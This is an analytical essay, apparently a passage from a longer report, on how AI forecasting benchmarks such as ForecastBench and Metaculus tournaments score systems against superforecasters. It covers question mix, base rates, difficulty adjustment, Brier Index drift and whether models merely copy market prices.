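The question must also have an answer that people can agree on. One of the market questions in ForecastBench's round of 28 September 2025 asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between 2 June and 30 September. A government would probably rather know whether the two countries were heading for war, and why, but an organiser can check a casualty count. Some questions still prove hard to settle, and organisers remove them. Metaculus used only questions without resolution problems when it compared AI programs with its professional forecasters in spring 2026. Removing problem questions is sensible, but messy events are probably the most likely to cause such problems, so they may be under-represented in the final score.

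The India–Pakistan question also had only two days of its four-month window left when forecasts were due, so a forecaster who had followed the news would have had very little left to predict. The same round included another market question, on whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, which may stay open for years.

Only questions that have resolved can give a definitive score, which favours short horizons. ForecastBench's original horizons for dataset questions were 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days, and three, five and ten years. A new system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits forecasts. If it has entered only one round by then, its dataset score uses only its 7-day and 30-day forecasts. Systems typically appear on the preliminary leaderboard after about ten days, when only the 7-day forecasts from that round have come due. The three-year forecasts from the first round,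 in July 2024, will not resolve until July 2027, and the ten-year forecasts not until 2034.

Under the 2024 rules, market questions also counted before they resolved. Until the outcome was known, the organisers compared each forecast with the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. This let long-range questions into the ranking early, but a good score on an unresolved question means only that a model agrees with the crowd.

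### How the mix can decide the ranking

The balance between question types matters because forecasters are seldom equally good at everything. Suppose forecaster A is better at predicting data series, and forecaster B is better at predicting one-off political events. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, might be these:

| | Data series | One-off events | Equal weight | 68% data series |
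|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.150 | 0.132 |
| Forecaster B | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.130 | 0.134 |

B wins comfortably if the two question types count equally. But dataset questions made up 68% of the original ForecastBench bank, and with that weighting the same forecasts put A slightly ahead. The ranking flips when dataset questions make up two-thirds of the total, because at that share A's advantage of 0.04 on them balances B's advantage of 0.08 on one-off events.

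Something similar happened in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, where a team of the ten best programs faced ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, on 99 questions. The head-to-head score, which is positive when the programs are more accurate, was −1.25 overall, a narrow win for the Pros. But it was −2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on the 21 numeric ones. At those scores, a tournament with only yes-or-no and numeric questions would have ended in a tie if about 42% of them had been numeric. Metaculus warns against giving the breakdown much weight because the samples are small. In the previous comparison, from the second quarter of 2025, the programs trailed on all three types.

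An overall score is a weighted average. If a fraction *w* of the questions are data series, it is

overall score = *w* × (score on data series) + (1 − *w*) × (score on one-off events)

A company whose questions come in different proportions can put its own *w* into the formula if the benchmark publishes a score for each type. This works only if the company's questions resemble the benchmark's questions of the same type. If the benchmark has no questions of some type, the company has no score to use for that type.

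### Are market questions what decision makers ask?

Good Judgment sells forecasts by professional superforecasters to governments, charities and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in what people conclude about AI forecasters. Its April 2026 piece *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* accepts that AI should do well on dataset questions, since these come with plenty of historical data, clear base rates and quick feedback. Developers also know the templates by now and can train for them. The company's main complaint is about the market questions, which make up the other half of the benchmark. Some resemble what its clients ask, but it describes others, such as the price of a commodity on a given date, as "dataset questions in market clothing".

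The company returned to the point in July, after an AI system had outranked the superforecasters on market questions for the first time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cited two of the Forecasting Research Institute's own examples, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records can settle both. Good Judgment says decision makers bring it different problems, such as new geopolitical situations, emerging risks and subjects with little data. Most of its client work also calls for a choice among several outcomes or a range of values, whereas ForecastBench includes only yes-or-no questions.

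This argument is partly right, but it conflates using a database to settle a question with using it to predict the answer. A sports database will settle the Messi question after the tournament, but it can't show beforehand who will get injured or which team will go out early. Likewise, ACLED could settle whether a ceasefire held without making that outcome easy to predict. A question is close to a data look-up if the past values of a series already give most of the answer. That may well be true of the question about the July temperature record, since temperatures change gradually and can be followed month by month, but it seems much less true of the question about Messi's goals.

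Good Judgment also gives examples of disguised look-ups rather than a count. If they make up 5% of market questions, the objection hardly matters, but if they make up 60%, the market half of the leaderboard largely repeats the dataset half. Anyone with the published question sets could estimate the share by classifying a few hundred questions. The objection is also awkward for the company, which in April called the superforecasters' lead on market questions "striking" and described the category as the closest to its clients' needs, although the same article pointed out the disguised look-ups.

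The Forecasting Research Institute agrees with part of the criticism. In its July article, it said that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions because these involve looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. It considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, since they "often require judgment about novel, one-off events", so it treated the new result as significant. Bastani and colleagues had already written that the benchmark covers "only one slice of forecasting ability" and that superforecasters might keep their lead on more complex questions. The planned quantile questions would partly address the complaint about yes-or-no answers, and new templates could make the dataset half less predictable for developers. But neither change would affect which questions people post on Polymarket.

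The remaining disagreement is therefore about how often market questions require the kind of judgment the Institute describes. Good Judgment would prefer a benchmark whose questions come from public and private decision makers. Forecasters could update their answers, and an open dashboard would show everyone's forecasts. Questions from decision makers would be closer to the problems of Good Judgment's clients, but decision makers also have blind spots, and they might well suggest questions about that week's news.

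A high ForecastBench score is currently good evidence that a system will give useful probabilities on clearly worded yes-or-no questions that resolve within weeks or months, if the subject has a good data series or an active forecasting community. It is weaker evidence that the system will do so for a crisis with few precedents. The score does not measure whether the system can work out what to ask. Good Judgment reports that in its trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or had ambiguous resolution criteria, though it gives no figures.

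### Conditional questions, distant events and AI progress

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Policy makers need such forecasts to compare the consequences of different choices. For *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) spoke with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute about how well AI forecasters handle these questions. About a year earlier, the Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, seemingly because they did not fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. The Institute is preparing a new experiment. Several forecasting companies, including FutureSearch and Mantic, already offer conditional forecasts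 to customers.

Alexander gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. ForecastBench's old question pairs came close to measuring it. If a model gives a recession a 20% chance, and a recession together with a record high in the stock market a 2% chance, its forecasts imply a 10% chance of a record high if there is a recession. But the software paired questions from the same source, and many of these presumably had little to do with each other. When two events are unrelated, a model can just multiply their probabilities, so the pair doesn't test whether it can estimate how one event affects another.

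Live testing of conditional questions is also wasteful. If each condition has a 10% chance of being met, organisers can expect to discard nine questions in ten. They can score the remaining questions, but they can't check what the model predicted would happen if the condition were not met.

Causal questions are even harder. Alexander's example is a forecaster who expects a weak economy in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The forecast may be correct only because a weak economy in 2026 both helps the Democrats win and continues into the next year. It would then get a good score without showing how electing Democrats affects the economy. Later observations can't settle the causal question, because the election happens only once.

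One proposed solution is to have an AI forecast many combinations of circumstances, such as election result, earlier economy and war, and then compare cases that differ only in who won. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for a model. To test whether AI systems can make causal forecasts at all, the Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. This gives them the alternative history that the real world doesn't provide. The experiment's usefulness depends on whether the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts is about the same in Freeciv as in politics, which is not yet known.

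The main problem with testing forecasts of distant events is that the outcomes aren't known yet. All the questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved between January and May 2026, and ForecastBench has no outcomes yet for its horizons of three years and longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides some indirect evidence from human forecasters. In 2022 the Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved, and the two groups were about equally accurate.

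Despite their record in earlier tournaments, the superforecasters had no visible advantage over specialists on these questions. Forecasting skill may carry over poorly to such subjects, or it may carry over well enough to make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. It is hard to tell which from 38 questions, none of which extended more than about three years ahead.

Forecasters with good general records have looked least reliable on AI progress. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. One failure Alexander cites is their summer 2026 forecast of only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of these seven famous mathematical problems.

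A 5% forecast for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.90, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see this with one in 20 such forecasts. The errors have mostly gone in the same direction, which is more worrying. Alexander links to Benjamin Todd's long list of them, but also notes that some experts don't think there is a problem. A list of failures leaves out the successes, and forecasts about AI are not independent. If progress in general is faster than people expected, they will be wrong about mathematics, coding and science at once, so twenty misses may come from only a few separate mistakes.

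Live benchmarks include some questions about AI, but often of a different sort. Metaculus lists AI among its spring topics, and one typical question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March. A forecaster can do well on that by knowing how slowly companies usually move. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own programs includes the advice that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", since the world usually changes slowly. That advice is probably sound for most of the tournament, but for a forecast about a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, it would have made the same kind of underestimate more likely.

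## Scoring rules, base rates and differences in question difficulty

Advice to favour the status quo works on most questions because a forecaster can get a respectable Brier score just by knowing how often events of a given kind happen. Suppose they happen with frequency *b*, and the forecaster says *b* every time. A share *b* of the questions resolve yes and score (1 − *b*)² each, and the rest score *b*² each, so the expected score is

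*b*(1 − *b*)² + (1 − *b*)*b*² = *b*(1 − *b*)

Always forecasting the base rate *b* gives an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for coin flips but only 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. The forecaster doesn't need to know the base rate exactly. Always forecasting *f* instead of *b* worsens the expected score by (*f* − *b*)², so saying 10% when the true rate is 5% worsens it by only 0.0025.

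Always answering "no" is cruder still. Its score equals the share of questions that resolve yes, so it beats always saying 50% whenever that share is below a quarter. On the 5% events it scores 0.05, almost as good as forecasting the base rate. A model can develop this bias without anyone intending it. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, cites a study by Pratt and colleagues, who attributed the apparent accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 model to a bias towards "no" that happened to suit questions with low base rates.

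### Rare events and coin flips

An average Brier score over mixed questions depends mostly on the uncertain ones. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a test of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% on the coin flips. Another knows only the 5% base rate but does somewhat better than chance on the coin flips.

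| | Coin flips | Rare events | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates only | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Better on coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The second forecaster wins clearly. If the rare events are coups or bank failures, most governments would rather hire the first.

Paleka and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% events from 60% events. Telling those apart lowers the coin-flip score only from 0.25 to 0.24, about a fifth of the improvement from perfect foresight on the rare questions. To match that improvement, a forecaster would have to sort the coin flips into groups that happen 72% and 28% of the time. Reaching 0.15 would require groups that happen 82% and 18% of the time, which takes considerable skill.

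The gap between the two forecasters is much smaller under the logarithmic score, where the one with perfect foresight averages 0.347 and the one who sorts the coin flips into 82% and 18% averages 0.338. Choosing between two respectable scoring rules therefore partly means deciding how much rare events should count.

Real question sets are just as uneven. In Karger and colleagues' 2024 results by subject, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a Brier score of 0.003 on health and biology and 0.224 on economics and business. The superforecasters averaged 0.001 and 0.134 on the same subjects. Both were nearly perfect on the health questions, so adding more of them would have improved both averages without showing much about who forecasts better.

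### Fitting a rate to each template

Templates make base rates easy to find. One ForecastBench question from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given 30-day period than its 30-day average over the previous year. Another asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. An entrant can download the history of each series and count how often the answer would have been yes in past months. For the swimming question the rate will be close to 100%, because world records are seldom broken in a given month. For the riot question it is probably below half, because a few violent months pull the average above the typical month. The entrant can make both forecasts without reading anything about Philippine politics or swimming, and can use the same rates in the next round.

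Murphy tested a rule of this kind on 200 dataset questions from two ForecastBench rounds in autumn 2025. The rule used no language model and forecast the base rate for each question's source and subtype. It scored 58.3 on the Brier Index, where always forecasting 50% scores 50. Four leading public entries scored between 57.6 and 61.4 on the questions they had answered, and only two of them, GPT-5 and Grok 4.20, beat the rule by a statistically significant margin. When the rule used the market price as its forecast on market questions, it scored 69.9 overall. The four entries scored between 69.5 and 70.8, and none differed significantly from the rule.

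Murphy's own forecasting system beat the rule, scoring 73.8, though in a backtest. Studying the particular question could therefore improve a score, but by less than the gap between 50 and 70 suggests. Murphy also considers the rule weak because it ignores everything specific to a question. An entrant who calculated a separate rate for each data series might do better.

Language models don't always use base rates well. Without any tools, the model in Murphy's tests scored 59.8 on dataset questions. When the prompt included the base rates, it scored 51.9, worse than if it had submitted those rates unchanged.

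Karger and colleagues included an even simpler entrant in their first results. It forecast 50% on every dataset question and repeated the crowd forecast on every market question. Its overall Brier score of 0.149 put it 17th on the 1,000-question set, just ahead of GPT-4o, which scored 0.150 when asked to reason step by step without being shown the crowd forecasts. The comparison favors the simple entrant because ForecastBench at the time scored unresolved market questions against the crowd forecast itself.

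On the dataset questions it scored 0.25, which is easier to beat than it looks. About four-fifths of the dataset forecasts were for the question pairs. Exactly one of a pair's four combinations comes true, so someone who knows nothing about the questions can say 25% for each and score 0.1875. Doing this for the pairs and saying 50% for the rest would have scored roughly 0.20 over all the dataset questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than that, at 0.162. GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning did worse, at 0.222, as did three ways of combining nine forecasts from leading models, which all scored about 0.24.

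Comparing a headline figure with a trivial baseline also changes how impressive it sounds. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues described the superforecasters' score of 0.081 as 68% of the way from always saying 50% to perfect prediction, and GPT-4.5's 0.101 as 60%. Murphy's rule averaged about 0.104, or 58% of the way, though on different questions and without an adjustment for difficulty.

### Calibration can mislead too

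Calibration doesn't solve this problem, because a forecaster who always gives the base rate is also well calibrated. It may even penalise the forecaster who understands the case better, as Paleka and colleagues show with an imaginary conclave of 100 cardinals. Two forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of becoming pope. The first gives every cardinal 1% and is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 is elected. The second gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. The second forecaster looks worse calibrated, because 20% of the cardinals given 10% become pope and none of those given 0.5% do, but these forecasts are far more informative.

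The other scores correctly rank the second forecaster higher, but by different margins. The average Brier score improves by 14%, from 0.0099 for the first forecaster to 0.0085 for the second, while the logarithmic score improves by 43%, from 0.056 to 0.032.

The small sample is part of the problem. With one winner and five front-runners, the measured rate among front-runners can only be 0% or 20%, never 10%. If such lists contained the winner half the time, the second forecaster would be almost perfectly calibrated over many conclaves.

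The result also depends on how the evaluator groups the forecasts. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* uses a common method of sorting forecasts into ten equal bins and measuring the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency in each. If the front-runners had received 9% instead of 10%, they would share the lowest bin with everyone else. The average forecast in that bin would be 0.9% against an actual rate of 1%, so the apparent fault would nearly disappear.

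That benchmark reports calibration alongside the Brier Index, which is useful because a forecaster can separate likely from unlikely events well and still be badly overconfident. Suppose half the events in a set happen, and a forecaster sorts them into a group that happens 80% of the time and a group that happens 20% of the time, but forecasts 95% and 5%. The average Brier score is 0.16 plus a penalty of 0.15², or 0.1825, which is better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. But a company that decides against insurance because a loss is forecast at 5% will suffer that loss four times as often as it expects.

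Meteorologists often split the Brier score into parts that measure calibration and discrimination (the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't). This works well when every forecast concerns the same kind of event, such as rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018) write in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the method does not carry over readily to tournaments that mix topics and time horizons. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration. If a system wins on all three, they recommend looking next at what it adds to other forecasts.

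### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

None of these measures corrects for differences in question difficulty. Those differences don't affect the ranking when everyone answers the same questions, but a live benchmark runs for years, and entrants who join at different times may answer different ones. GPT-4.5 has no questions in common with the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024, seven months before OpenAI released it. Murphy found that question difficulty explained 62% of the variance in scores, so a comparison of raw averages could easily show little more than who got the easier questions.

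ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For dataset questions, it gets the estimate from a two-way fixed-effects model, which describes each score as a sum:

score = μ + α + γ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α is how much worse than average the forecaster is, γ is how much harder than average the question is, and ε is what remains. The software fits all forecasters and questions together, and forecasters who took part in several rounds link the rounds.

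For example, suppose the superforecasters average 0.10 in an early round. An old model scores 0.14 on the same questions and 0.20 in a later round, where a new model scores 0.17. The old model's results suggest that the later questions were harder by 0.06. The new model would then have scored about 0.11 in the early round, so it trails the superforecasters by about 0.01, rather than the 0.07 difference between their raw scores.

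This reasoning assumes that the old model forecasts equally well in both rounds, but its knowledge goes stale. This makes later questions look harder than they are and gives newer models too much credit. That is presumably why ForecastBench excludes a model from the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's code and data, mentions this rule.

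### The market as a measure of difficulty

For market questions on the main leaderboard, ForecastBench uses the market's Brier score as the question's difficulty, γ. If *m* is the price on the day forecasts are due and *o* is the outcome, then γ = (*m* − *o*)². An entrant that matches that price gets an adjusted score of zero, and a negative score means the entrant beat the market.

This measure combines difficulty with luck. If the market gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the question counts as very hard (0.81), even though one in ten such events should not happen. Subtracting the luck is useful because it affected the other forecasters too. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.64 − 0.81, or −0.17, if the event doesn't happen, and 0.04 − 0.01, or 0.03, if it does. If 90% was the correct probability, the expected adjusted score is 0.01, which is the penalty for being ten points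 off.

The market's Brier score also stays fixed once a question has resolved. Dominus found that none of the 2,987 difficulty estimates for market questions on the main leaderboard changed over five days in August 2026. All 2,987 changed on a separate leaderboard for models without tools, where ForecastBench uses fixed effects to estimate difficulty for market questions too. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that the two leaderboards differ because entrants on the main one can look up the current market price, which makes that price a fair standard for them.

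Subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's score does not separately reward original insight. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, proves that the subtraction cannot change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, because everyone has the same amount subtracted. In 25 ForecastBench rounds, the ranking with the subtraction was identical to the plain Brier ranking every time. The subtraction can change the ranking only when forecasters answered different sets of questions.

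In that case, the adjustment is fair only if the gap between a forecaster's score and the market's is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus tested this on 423,396 resolved market forecasts and found that it wasn't. When the market's Brier score was 0.1 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher, so forecasters who faced harder questions came out looking better. Dominus found much the same pattern after grouping questions by how close the price was to 50%, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The average forecaster's adjusted score differed by 0.035 between the two extreme groups, about twice the superforecasters' lead of 0.0173 over the market.

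The spread was only 0.013 among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market, which are a better guide to how strong forecasters behave. When Dominus corrected for the mix of questions the superforecasters had faced, their adjusted score barely changed, moving from −0.0173 to −0.0179. An entrant with a more lopsided set of questions could gain or lose more.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. Dominus reports that the difficulty-adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The correlation was 0.81 for Metaculus's Peer Score, which compares a forecaster with others on the same question, and 0.78 for a version of the Brier Skill Score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast. Some simulations deliberately used questions whose difficulty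 for the market differed from their difficulty for the forecasters. These results are good evidence that adjusting for difficulty produces more accurate rankings, though simulated forecasters' errors may be more regular than those of real forecasters.

### The Brier Index and its drift

A Brier score of 0.086 means little to most people. In March 2026, ForecastBench adopted a new scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

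Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The index runs from 0, for a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time, to 100, for one who is certain and right every time. The superforecasters' score of 0.086 became 70.6. Someone who said 70.6% for every event that happened and 29.4% for every event that didn't would also score 70.6. A forecaster who said 51% for every event that happened and 49% for every event that didn't would be on the right side every time but score 51, so the index is not a percentage of correct answers.

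The same improvement in Brier score can raise the index by different amounts. Going from 0.25 to 0.24 adds one point, but going from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4. Kučinskas and colleagues extended past progress in a straight line and, using the same forecasts, projected that AI systems would catch up with the superforecasters in March 2027 on the Brier score and May 2027 on the index. Both dates had error margins of about a year either way, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July 2026.

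Kučinskas and colleagues also made a mathematical mistake when they first described the rescaled index as strictly proper, like the Brier score. A reader objected that on a single question the index reduces to the distance between forecast and outcome, which encourages exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an index of 58 by forecasting 70%, but an index of 70 by forecasting 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction and published an addendum explaining why the ranking is unaffected. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the root, so the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears over hundreds of questions.

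Difficulty adjustment adds another complication, because an adjusted score can be negative and a negative number has no real square root. ForecastBench deals with this on market questions by first adding the average difficulty of the resolved questions. That average changes as more questions resolve, and in 2026 it rose by 36.9% in four months. Dominus traced the effect on the superforecasters, whose forecasts date from 2024:

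| Market questions | 9 April 2026 | 11 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty added | 0.0562 | 0.0769 |
| Sum | 0.0389 | 0.0596 |
| Published Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The superforecasters lost 4.7 points without changing a forecast or doing any worse against the market. Their lead over a forecaster exactly as accurate as the market also shrank, from 4.0 points to 3.3.

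The drift in the scale hid most of the progress AI systems made between April and August. The best AI score on market questions was 75.8 in April, as Good Judgment correctly reported, and 76.6 in August. But an entry with the April leader's adjusted score would have received only about 72 on the August scale.

The drift adds the same amount to everyone's score on a given day, so it could not by itself have put an AI system ahead of the superforecasters. It can distort comparisons between index values from different months, so the adjusted score is safer for those.

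## Copying the market price

An entrant can get an adjusted score near zero on a market question by copying the market price, without forecasting anything. The crowd has already put a probability on the outcome, and Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Market forecasts can also be accurate: Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions*, reported on a study in which the prediction market Kalshi did better than professional forecasters. A system that copies a price of 97% gets the same score as one that arrived at 97% by studying the event.

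### What the price is worth to a model

When ForecastBench's organisers build a question set, typically ten days before forecasts are due, they record the market price of each market question, known as the freeze value. Bastani and colleagues explain that the organisers include this price in their prompts for the main leaderboard but leave it out for the Baseline leaderboard, which covers models without tools.

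They also run some of their own models on the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 such runs. Without the price, the median score on the Brier Index was 51.5, barely above the 50 earned by always forecasting 50%. With the price, it was 68.1, and 29 of the 30 runs improved. In Brier scores, where lower is better, the median fell from about 0.235 to about 0.102. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 0.085, so the models typically did slightly worse than the price they were given.

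It is clearer that the price helps than how much it helps. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* includes a similar comparison for 17 base models in the July 2024 round. The price helped all 17, but the median improvement in Brier score was only 0.033, about a quarter of what Dominus's medians imply. The two analyses cover different runs, which may explain the difference.

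The best evidence of outright copying comes from Bastani and colleagues, who are on the benchmark's staff. They found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 led all the AI systems on market questions, although several newer models had entered.

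Copying can also hide progress. AI scores on market questions were improving by 0.015 Brier points a year on the main leaderboard, but by 0.036 on the Baseline leaderboard, where models had to produce their own estimates. When a model copies an accurate market price, a better successor has little room to improve on its score, and may rank lower if it relies more on its own reasoning.

### The score of a pure copier

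How high would an entrant score by copying every price? Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, answered this in a forum post in August 2026, using ForecastBench's public code and 423,396 resolved market forecasts. The formula is

copier's index = 100 × (1 − √(*C* + *d*))

*C* is the market's average Brier score on the day forecasts are due, which was 0.0769, and *d* is the increase in Brier score from using an older price. On 3,175 questions where Dominus had both prices, the due-date price scored 0.0767 and the freeze value 0.0843, so *d* is 0.0076 and the copier scores 70.93. If the copier uses the due-date price, *d* is zero and it scores 72.26.

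Entrants with web access can look up the market price on the due date and submit it, as Bastani and colleagues had already pointed out. Dominus overlooks this in calling the higher figure unreachable by copying because no prompt contained the due-date price. So 70.93 is better treated as the score for copying the price in the prompt, and 72.26 as the score for copying the live market price. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below the first figure and 239 at or below the second. The 35 entries in between could have reached their scores by copying a more recent price, without any forecasting.

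The Forecasting Research Institute's documents confirm most of the method, including the measure of difficulty and the ten-day gap. The estimate of *d* is Dominus's own and assumes that a copier would face a typical mix of questions. Both copier scores change as more questions resolve.

### Testing 527 entries against the market

Dominus then tested each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. The test drew 2,000 random samples of each entry's questions, with repeats allowed, to see how much the entry's average adjusted score could vary by luck. In this test, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

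Both counts include a correction for the number of tests. If all 527 entries were exactly as good as the market, an ordinary test would still declare about 13 of them better by chance. The correction, called the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of such false discoveries to 5%. For a single entry to stand out from 527, a result as good as its own must have a probability of less than about one in 10,000 if the entry has no real edge. That probability is its p-value. The two entries that came closest were a system from the company Cassi AI and the median forecast of 39 superforecasters from July 2024:

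| | Adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi, May 2026 entry | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

The superforecasters and Cassi would both pass an ordinary test. Dominus argues that this test is fair for them because other people had named them in public weeks before the analysis. The argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison group from the start, but less so for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system because it had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, presumably on much the same forecasts that Dominus later tested. The best of several hundred entries is likely to have been lucky as well as good, and naming it in July doesn't correct for that luck if the same forecasts are used again.

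The corrected test is also hard to pass with few questions. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. Judging by the width of their interval, they would have needed a lead of roughly 0.032 to pass, which is nearly twice their actual lead and about a third of the market's Brier score on those questions (0.1003). So a few entrants could be better than the market even though none demonstrably beat it.

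The 442 losses are easier to explain. If a price is about right, randomly departing from it by 20 percentage points worsens the score by an average of 0.04 per question. ForecastBench's own models have mostly worked without access to news, so there is little reason to expect their forecasts to be better than the prices set by traders who have it.

However, Dominus's statement that these 442 did worse than "the price they were shown" isn't quite accurate. The test compares them with the due-date price, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompts. A system that repeated every freeze value would trail that newer price by about 0.0076 on average, and over a couple of thousand questions it might well end up among the 442.

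For the same reason, the two leaders probably beat the price they were shown by more than the table suggests. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* reports a market Brier score of 0.131 on nearly the same superforecaster questions, probably because it uses the older price. The superforecasters scored 0.087 in that analysis, 0.044 better than the market, although some of that lead could come from having ten more days of news.

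### Knowing something the market doesn't

A forecaster can have a worse Brier score than the market and still provide useful information. For example, a system's forecasts might be badly overconfident but reflect political risks that traders miss. Those forecasts would score poorly on their own, but combining them with the market price would give better forecasts than using the price alone.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* compares two statistical models, one that predicts outcomes from the price alone and one that also uses the AI system's forecast, by how much probability each gives to what happened. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds and 370,972 forecasts, adding the AI forecast raised the average log-likelihood by 0.0012, or about 0.1% more probability on the true outcome. The gain did not grow between 2024 and 2026. Adding an individual superforecaster's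 forecast raised the log-likelihood by an average of 0.091, about 75 times as much, or almost 10% more probability on the true outcome.

The human figure comes from one round, in which 23 people answered about 28 market questions each. On the same 56 questions, the estimated gap between people and models was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so the true gap could be very small.

The near-zero result for models applies mainly to ForecastBench's standard runs, not to systems built to do research. Outside entries with search tools did slightly better, at 0.0040, but that average falls to about zero without their best round. When Alur and colleagues backtested their search-based forecaster on heavily traded questions, it did worse than the market price, but a blend of the two beat the price alone. Unless leaks produced the improvement, this suggests that a system can add information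 to the market price without beating it.

### What a close match proves

Many entries closely resemble the market. Of 531 sets of forecasts that Dominus examined, 77 had a correlation with the market price above 0.95, including nine above 0.99. An anonymous entry called red-lizard, one of the top 30, was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its questions.

None of this proves copying, because the outside teams don't publish their prompts and nobody else can tell whether a system used the freeze value, looked up a live price or reached a similar number independently. Half the questions are priced near 0% or 100%, so any competent forecaster's answers will correlate highly with the market and often fall within half a point of it. The evidence of copying is stronger for GPT-4.5 because the organisers know its prompt included the freeze value, and about a fifth of its answers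 matched that value exactly.

Cassi's method is only partly public. Kučinskas and colleagues report that one of its earlier entries was named "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests an adjustment based on the crowd's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute describes how Cassi's system generates search queries, filters news and combines several models, but not how it uses market prices. If Cassi's lead over the market is real, copying market prices can't fully explain it.

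Shared errors may be better evidence of copying than shared forecasts. A model that only copies the market price makes the same error as the market on every question, so the correlation between their errors is 1. For the models in *TimeSeek* (2026), another test on prediction markets, that correlation was between 0.19 and 0.41, so they weren't simply repeating the price.

The superforecasters also had the market price, which was provided as a freeze value for all 90 market questions in the human set. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another described moving towards a more confident crowd. This is sensible forecasting, and it would be odd to call it copying only when a machine does it. Both should be judged by whether they improve on the price.

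### The Federal Reserve test

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The following details come from Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result. The newspaper backtested the system on decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls on what the model could know. The system did about as well as the market. It wrote in its explanation of its April 2026 forecast that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and before the September 2025 meeting it listed Polymarket and a tracker based on futures prices among its starting points. The Financial Times concluded that the system lacked "the judgment to see where the market errs".

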